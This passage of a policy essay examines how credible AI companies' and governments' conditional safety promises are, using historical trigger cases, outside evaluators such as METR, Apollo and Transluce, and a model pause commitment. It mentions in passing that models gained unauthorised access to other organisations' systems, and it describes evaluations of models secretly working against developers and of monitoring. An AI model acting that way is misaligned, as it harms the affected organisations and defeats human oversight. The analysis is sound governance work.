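Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that assessment, and outsiders could not check it against the government's because the government published neither the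 order nor its reasons.

The legal basis was also unclear. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department had most likely used a 2018 law that lets it privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used one this broadly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that ordinary export rules covered the models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule would have created a category for model weights, giving companies a trigger they could see in advance. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule and, thirteen months later, acted without such a trigger.

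*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, called the directive the compulsory approval system that the June 2 order had disclaimed. That fairly describes the directive's effect, but the order said only that it created no licensing requirement itself. It did not promise that officials would never use other laws.

Anthropic restored both models to their previous users on July 1, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the company had promised officials access to future frontier models before release. The company also hoped that its work with the government would become the basis of industry-wide rules. In practice, the government therefore got much of what the executive order had called voluntary.

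The episode showed that the government could stop a model already in wide use and was willing to do so, but companies learned very little from it about how to avoid the same treatment. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the country has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A company that doesn't know what would trigger government action can't easily build safeguards to avoid it, and may do better to spend its money on good relations with officials.

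Secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. In February the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over military use of its models, so some people suspected that the June directive was a further punishment. If the government had announced a standard beforehand, others could have checked whether Anthropic's and its rivals' models met it. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have partly achieved this by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

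*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) described a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework for the government's reviews. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### A conditional treaty and a promise of restraint

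In late 2024, campaigners proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would include at least the United States and China. Once AI came too close to escaping human control, each country would halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. The member countries' public AI safety institutes would set this threshold. Developers could continue to build general-purpose systems if they showed that the risk of losing control was below a very low limit, such as 0.002% a year, a figure the campaigners took from nuclear reactors.

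If ten systems each ran at that level of risk for ten years, the total risk would be about 0.2%. But nobody knows how to measure a risk that small in an AI system. A strict institute could therefore halt nearly every advanced model for lack of proof, while a lenient one could accept nearly any argument. The institutes are independent of the companies, but they are part of governments that would not want to stop while a rival continued.

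The campaigners thought the treaty would be easier to accept because all existing AI was far below the dangerous level. A country could have signed in 2024 expecting to give up nothing for years. By the end of 2026, after several models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, a country signing the same treaty would have expected to give up much more. Sceptics asked how countries would verify one another's compliance, and whether it was wise to race to the dangerous level and then rely on everyone to stop.

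In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered a promise that the United States could make alone. They imagined American AI giving the country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against every other state indefinitely. They were not certain this was possible, but a fearful rival might start a war to prevent it. To reduce that danger, the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained the power to do so.

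This is a clear case of a promise about an event that the promiser may think will never happen. It also gets harder to believe just when it matters, for two reasons that Patell and Guest describe. The power shift problem is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that has become far more powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues had the same worry about a company that owed windfall profits. The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change as its leaders change or as power tempts them. A sincere promise from one president may mean little to the next, as the fate of Biden's reporting rule showed.

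A public promise binds a government only if somebody can punish it for breaking the promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use its advantage this way. Their other options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave.

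The promise can still work if rivals only partly believe it. Suppose a rival government would lose 100 if the United States destroyed its independence and 20 if it started a preventive war. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it prefers peace only if it thinks the chance that the United States would abuse that advantage is below 20%. If it thinks the advantage is only 40% likely, it prefers peace as long as the chance of abuse is below 50%. Patell and Guest similarly conclude, without these numbers, that restraint is hard to make credible when everyone knows the advantage is coming and easier when rivals are unsure. The United States would thus do better to establish its promise early, before rivals become convinced that it will gain the advantage.

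### Four older promises whose triggers occurred

Nobody can yet observe whether a government would keep a promise about decisive AI capabilities. But other conditional promises have already been kept, broken or amended, so we can compare them with the theory's prediction that a promiser will choose whichever of the three harms it least.

| Promise | Who judged the trigger | Was the action automatic? | Who bore the cost of keeping it | Did it hold? |
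|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank pandemic bonds, 2017 | An outside firm, using official figures | Yes | Investors | Yes, but the money came late |
| State abortion bans, 2005–2022 | The US Supreme Court, plus a state official in some states | In some states | Mainly women seeking abortions, and doctors | In ten of thirteen states at first |
| US budget cuts, 2011 | Nobody needed to; the law set a sum and a deadline | Yes, unless Congress changed the law | Federal agencies, their staff and the public | Partly, for a few years |
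| EU no-bailout rule, 1992 | The governments that had made the promise | No | Greece and its creditors, and countries exposed to a wider crisis | Not in substance |

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors handed over their money at the start and earned interest about 6.5 or 11 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on the bond. If a serious outbreak met the conditions, some or all of their money would go to poor countries. Investors could not break the promise because the World Bank already held the cash.

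When COVID-19 came, the bonds and contracts paid out about $196 million, the most they could pay for a coronavirus. The terms required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak and set minimums for deaths, spread between countries and continued growth. In mid-April 2020, when the world had recorded more than two million cases, the World Bank announced that the conditions had been met. Divided among 64 countries, the money came to about $3 million each. An Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the bonds, because hardly anyone died outside Congo. The payment was secure, but under the trigger that investors and the World Bank had agreed on, it came too late in one emergency and not at all in the other.

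The abortion laws took longer to be triggered. Thirteen states had passed bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting the right to abortion. South Dakota passed its ban in 2005, 17 years before the Court overturned *Roe* on June 24, 2022. Bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota applied immediately, though courts briefly suspended some of them. Other states had a waiting period or needed an official to certify the ruling. By the end of August, ten of the bans were wholly or mostly in force, and courts had blocked those in North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming.

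These laws held because the legislators who supported them wanted the trigger to occur. They had little to lose themselves by keeping the promise, and withdrawing it would have angered their supporters. Nine of the thirteen states passed their laws between 2019 and 2022, as the Court became more conservative and the trigger more likely. By contrast, AI companies that dreaded their triggers tended to loosen their promises as the triggers approached. Not all the bans lasted, however. Missouri's voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution in 2024, after seeing the ban in operation.

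In the Budget Control Act of 2011, Congress promised automatic cuts that it intended to be so painful that it would never have to make them. If Congress failed to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction by January 2012, the cuts would run for nine years at about $109 billion a year, half of it from defence. The committee responsible for finding an agreement failed in November 2011. In October 2012, President Obama still said of the cuts, "It will not happen."

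The automatic cuts did happen, though Congress delayed them for two months and reduced the first year's total to about $85 billion, or 78% of the original. The government put about 650,000 civilian defence workers on unpaid leave. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights in April 2013, Congress passed a remedy in less than a week. It then raised the spending limits in a series of two-year deals, by $63 billion for 2014 and 2015 and by $80 billion for the next two years. In 2018 it raised that year's limits by $143 billion, which made them higher than they would have been without any automatic cuts.

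Amending the law became easier for Congress over time. Cancelling the cuts required a deal between the parties, and while they could not agree on one, the cuts went ahead although few people in either party liked them. Once both parties wanted more spending, amending the law was easy. Making the cuts automatic made the promise much stronger than a statement of intent, but a majority that no longer wanted the promise could still undo it.

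The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which laid the ground for the euro, included a no-bailout rule under which EU member states would not be liable for one another's government debts. Lenders do not seem to have worried much about the rule, since in 2006 Greece paid only about 0.3 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years. They may have assumed that somebody would help Greece if it ran out of money, or they may have underestimated the chance that it would run out.

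In May 2010 the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion, €80 billion of it from the euro countries. A week later they announced arrangements worth up to €750 billion for any euro country in trouble. Banks in France and Germany held tens of billions of euros of Greek debt, so refusing to help would have hurt the governments that had promised not to take over each other's debts. Because the help came as loans, the governments could argue that they were not taking over Greece's debts and so had not broken the promise. The EU's highest court accepted similar reasoning in 2012. The governments also amended the treaty to explicitly allow a permanent rescue fund.

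The rule still had some value. Greece had to accept severe spending cuts in return for the loans, and in 2012 private lenders wrote off 53.5% of the face value of about €200 billion of Greek debt. But anyone who had counted on the rule to make other governments leave Greece to deal with its creditors alone was wrong.

All four outcomes fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence for it than they may seem, because once a government has kept or broken a promise, it is easy to conclude that it had more to lose by doing the opposite. A stricter test would estimate, before the trigger occurs, what the government would lose by keeping the promise and by breaking it, and then predict which it will do.

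The cases also differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. The pandemic bonds had an outside judge, automatic payment and money set aside, so we can't tell which of these was necessary. The budget cuts show that automatic action isn't always enough. One court decision triggered all thirteen abortion laws, so they aren't independent tests.

Well-known cases are a biased sample because people remember promises that ended in a crisis or a public fight. The trigger also occurred in all four cases, so the sample leaves out promises that worked by preventing the trigger. If Congress had reached a deal in 2011 to avoid the automatic cuts, few people would now remember the threat. A fairer sample would come from a list of conditional promises compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

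## What makes a conditional promise more credible?

The pandemic bonds paid out because an outside firm decided whether the trigger had been met and the World Bank already held the investors' money. AI companies have rarely bound themselves so tightly. A company that cares only about its own losses will keep a promise if it would lose more by breaking or amending it than by keeping it, so anything that increases those losses makes the promise more credible. A promise is also more credible if the company has to give something up early, while outsiders can still watch what it does.

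### An outside judge of the trigger

A company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold can usually find a defensible reason to say it hasn't. An outside judge removes that option if the judge can see the evidence and the verdict has consequences. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets an outsider declare that a trigger has been met, but since autumn 2026 both have let outsiders examine their work and publish some of what they find.

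In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team uses company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices.

METR's work soon involved a real trigger, Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version that METR read, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated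 that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of only the public report could not have known how close the decision was.

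In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

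An earlier METR review had weaker formal protections, since Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had also seen data on computing, staffing and AI use. Deeper access gives a company more to redact, so the right to publish does not by itself show how much the public will learn. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has since given up its veto.

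Some critics think METR is the wrong judge. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

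METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also criticized Anthropic's work publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February case on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That is good evidence of independence, but Gyges is right about authority. An evaluator that a company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient when the stakes are highest. A fixed-term contract would reduce that pressure, and a law requiring access would reduce it more.

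A judge's assessment can also come too late. The UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model was released, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

In September Altman matched Anthropic's offer and promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

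| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would secretly work against their developers (six people, four months) | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (six weeks) | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
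| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These rights let readers know what is missing, so they can discount a reassuring conclusion.

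The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. A company will probably reach a threshold for automated research with a model it has not released, and Transluce could not tell the public if it saw this happen. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee has some real power. According to the group Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback, though the group lacked details of when and why.

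OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical, so a delay of more than four weeks would have kept an assessor's findings from the public until the model was on sale.

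According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that the access falls short, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but he also thought it fell far short of the promise.

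### Scores for promises already due

Altman's promise of access did not depend on any unlikely event, yet OpenAI delivered only part of it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. It uses a detailed scoring guide to grade sixteen companies' public disclosures against eight commitments that companies began making in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

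A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study could credit only what companies made public, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. But outsiders who cannot see a company keep its promise have no more reason to trust that company afterwards. These scores are not comparable with the low grades for safety frameworks, which were based on what companies wrote.

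Most of the White House promises were to do fairly ordinary things, such as testing models and publishing reports. If outsiders could see companies doing only about half of this, they should be cautious about promises that would require a company to stop its main business.

### Leaving less to decide later

A company can make a breach easier to recognise by specifying the obligation in advance. OpenAI had not done this for Critical models, so when Astra arrived, nobody outside the company could tell how long a halt should last.

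A detailed obligation can still fail if the company narrows it just before it takes effect, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 security standard. Some safety claims are also too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra's point applies less to promises about conduct, because an evaluator can check whether a training run has stopped without knowing how dangerous the model is.

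A promise that takes effect automatically goes further, because nobody has to decide whether to keep it. A company could rent its computing under a contract that suspends large training runs unless an evaluator renews permission every month. If there were a dispute, training would stay off until somebody settled it. OpenAI's monitoring has a small version of this rule. Staff should pause work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. However, an automatic obligation needs protection against amendment, or the company will change it before it takes effect. Automatic cuts to the US budget lasted only until Congress wanted to spend more.

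### Notice, deposits and legal duties

A notice period keeps the old promise in force for a while after the company decides to change it. California gets only 21 days' notice of certain changes at OpenAI, and SB 53 requires no advance notice. Neither rule would have made much difference to Anthropic, which spent a year preparing to drop its promise to pause. If Anthropic had been required to give a year's notice in February 2026, the promise would still have been in force in November, when METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

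Long notice also delays the correction of mistakes. A company that expects to want a change may give notice as a precaution, long before it needs to.

A firm can make breaking its promise more expensive by placing money with a third party, to be forfeited if it does. The careless firm in the earlier signalling example would lose $10 billion by pausing and only $4 billion by breaking its word. If it also had to forfeit a $7 billion deposit, breaking its word would cost $11 billion, so it would pause. If the trigger were 10% likely, the deposit would raise the expected cost of signing from $0.4 billion to $1 billion, and the firm would no longer sign in return for $0.5 billion of goodwill.

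A deposit can also deter the careful firm. If money held in trust earns two percentage points less than the firm could earn elsewhere, a $7 billion deposit costs it $140 million a year, or $420 million over three years. A 10% chance of a pause costing $2 billion adds an expected $200 million, bringing the total to $620 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth.

A third party makes the promise more credible only if it wants the promise kept. A state that must consent to changes is better suited to this role than a business partner such as Microsoft, which could trade away its rights.

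Legal duties put a public authority in that position. They can make secrecy risky for companies and let a court impose a penalty that no company would choose for itself. But if the law only requires companies to follow their own policies, it gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI's document for California, for instance, contains no explicit duty to halt development.

### Paying part of the cost early

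Outsiders learn little from a promise until its trigger occurs, so a company can show them more by accepting smaller obligations with earlier triggers. If it has to slow a training run for a week at a modest threshold, whether it does so is some evidence of how it will treat a larger obligation. Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards without proof of danger gave outsiders this kind of evidence.

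The early obligation has to require something new, which OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement did not. Even if a promiser makes a real sacrifice, that is good evidence only that it would make other sacrifices of a similar size.

A company that prepares to keep its promise would lose less by keeping it. It might build safeguards before it needs them, keep enough cash to survive six months without a new model, or rehearse a pause to find out what goes wrong. These preparations would make it more likely to stop even if nobody outside the company had noticed them. Anthropic promised to prepare its finances for a pause, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

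An insincere company might still spend money on security and monitoring, because security also protects trade secrets and better monitoring makes products more reliable. Cash reserved for a pause is better evidence of sincerity, because the company could have invested it in computing.

### When a firm promise requires the wrong act

All this assumes that keeping the promise would be good. Karnofsky argued for flexibility on the grounds that nobody can define the right circumstances for a pause well enough to commit to it, and a precise promise does create dangers. A company that promised to stop all training might find a serious flaw in a model already in use and be unable to train it to behave better. If the company stopped while a careless rival was three months behind, the rival might soon take the lead.

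A heavy obligation can also give a company a reason to hide problems. METR has acknowledged that requiring developers to disclose risks may lead them to avoid discovering any, according to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur. Suppose a company that is caught hiding a crossed threshold must still pause and also loses $6 billion. If the pause costs $3 billion, hiding is cheaper whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. If the obligation costs only $300 million, hiding is cheaper only if that chance is below about 5%.

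Smaller obligations at earlier triggers make honesty easier and leave time to discover that a threshold was badly chosen. Embedded evaluators make concealment harder, and they could excuse a company from an obligation that had become harmful if the promise gave them that power. A maximum length for the pause limits how far a rival can get ahead, and spending on safeguards shortens the pause.

A mistaken trigger does more harm when a promise takes effect automatically, because nobody can prevent it from stopping useful work. A large deposit gives a company more reason to keep its tests vague and penalizes it for correcting an honest error. Long notice periods have the same effects. These features are safest when somebody outside the company can approve a correction quickly and the obligation is narrow enough that a false alarm does limited harm.

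A clause that lets a company drop its promise because of what rivals do is probably unavoidable, but the company should face some consequence for using it. METR originally suggested that the company admit to the authorities that its own work is unsafe, which still looks better than the clauses companies have adopted since.

### Rewriting one promise

Imagine that an AI company publishes one sentence, "We will pause if a model can automate our research." An outsider should ask:

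- What would count as automating research, and how would anyone measure it?
- What happens if the measurements are uncertain?
- Who decides, what can they see, and can they publish without permission?
- Which work would stop, how soon, and what would let it start again?
- Can the company change the promise before the trigger occurs?
- What would it lose by breaking the promise, and who would make it pay?
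- What has it already done to prepare?
- Would it still pause if a rival were close behind?

The sentence answers none of these questions, and the difficulty of measuring whether its condition has been met could be enough to make it ineffective. Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had said that AI could not replace them, as many as 17% of all staff might have disagreed (at the usual 95% confidence level).

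METR's own measurements were much more thorough but still very uncertain. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used about fifteen interviews, internal data, and an index that combines many test scores. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. These results would not trigger a promise that required proof that progress had doubled, but they would trigger one that applied unless the company could rule out a doubling.

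How the promise words the cause also matters. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, so a company could truthfully report that progress had doubled but that AI had not doubled it.

A stricter version of the promise might run as follows:

1. Every three months, an evaluator that we do not pay will estimate how fast our models are improving compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It will see whatever our research leaders see, and will publish its estimate within 14 days without our approval.
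2. We will treat a threshold as reached unless the evaluator's whole 95% confidence interval lies below it.
3. At double the old pace, we will publish the safeguards we would need before resuming work after a pause, and will rehearse a pause for one week.
4. At triple the old pace, if the evaluator finds that AI is the main cause, we will stop training more capable models within seven days. We will also stop using our newest model to develop its successors. We may continue safety research and repairs to released models.
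5. The pause will end when the evaluator finds that we have the published safeguards, or after 180 days.
6. A trustee will hold $4 billion of our money for three years, and will give it to a public health charity if we fail to pause, deny the evaluator access or withdraw this promise.
7. We may correct a mistake at once if the evaluator publicly agrees. Any other change requires a year's notice.
8. If a less careful rival is about to overtake us, we may resume early, but only after the evaluator confirms this and we tell our staff and the government in writing that our work is not yet safe.

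A company with METR's November figures for Anthropic would have to publish its safeguards and rehearse a pause almost immediately. It would be just short of the main trigger, because the top of the interval was 2.8. Signing would therefore mean accepting a substantial chance of a real pause.

Suppose a pause costs $20 million a day and signing earns $0.5 billion in goodwill. A careful firm has most of the safeguards and would resume after 15 days, at a cost of $300 million. A careless firm would have to wait the full 180 days and lose $3.6 billion, but it would still pause, because breaching would forfeit $4 billion. Holding the deposit for three years also costs each firm $240 million. The careful firm therefore gains by signing if the chance of the main trigger is below about 87%, while the careless firm gains only if that chance is below about 7%. With the original sentence, a breach might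 cost each firm $50 million in bad press, so both would sign even if the trigger were certain.

Under the new version, if the safeguards take years to build, the company can still resume without them after six months. A longer limit would protect the public better, but it might deter a careful firm that was unsure how the evaluator would rule. The evaluator would also need many more people than METR used for its November assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

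A company might reasonably negotiate over the size of the deposit or the length of the pause, but it would have a weaker case for refusing to let the evaluator publish its estimate. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish the figure.
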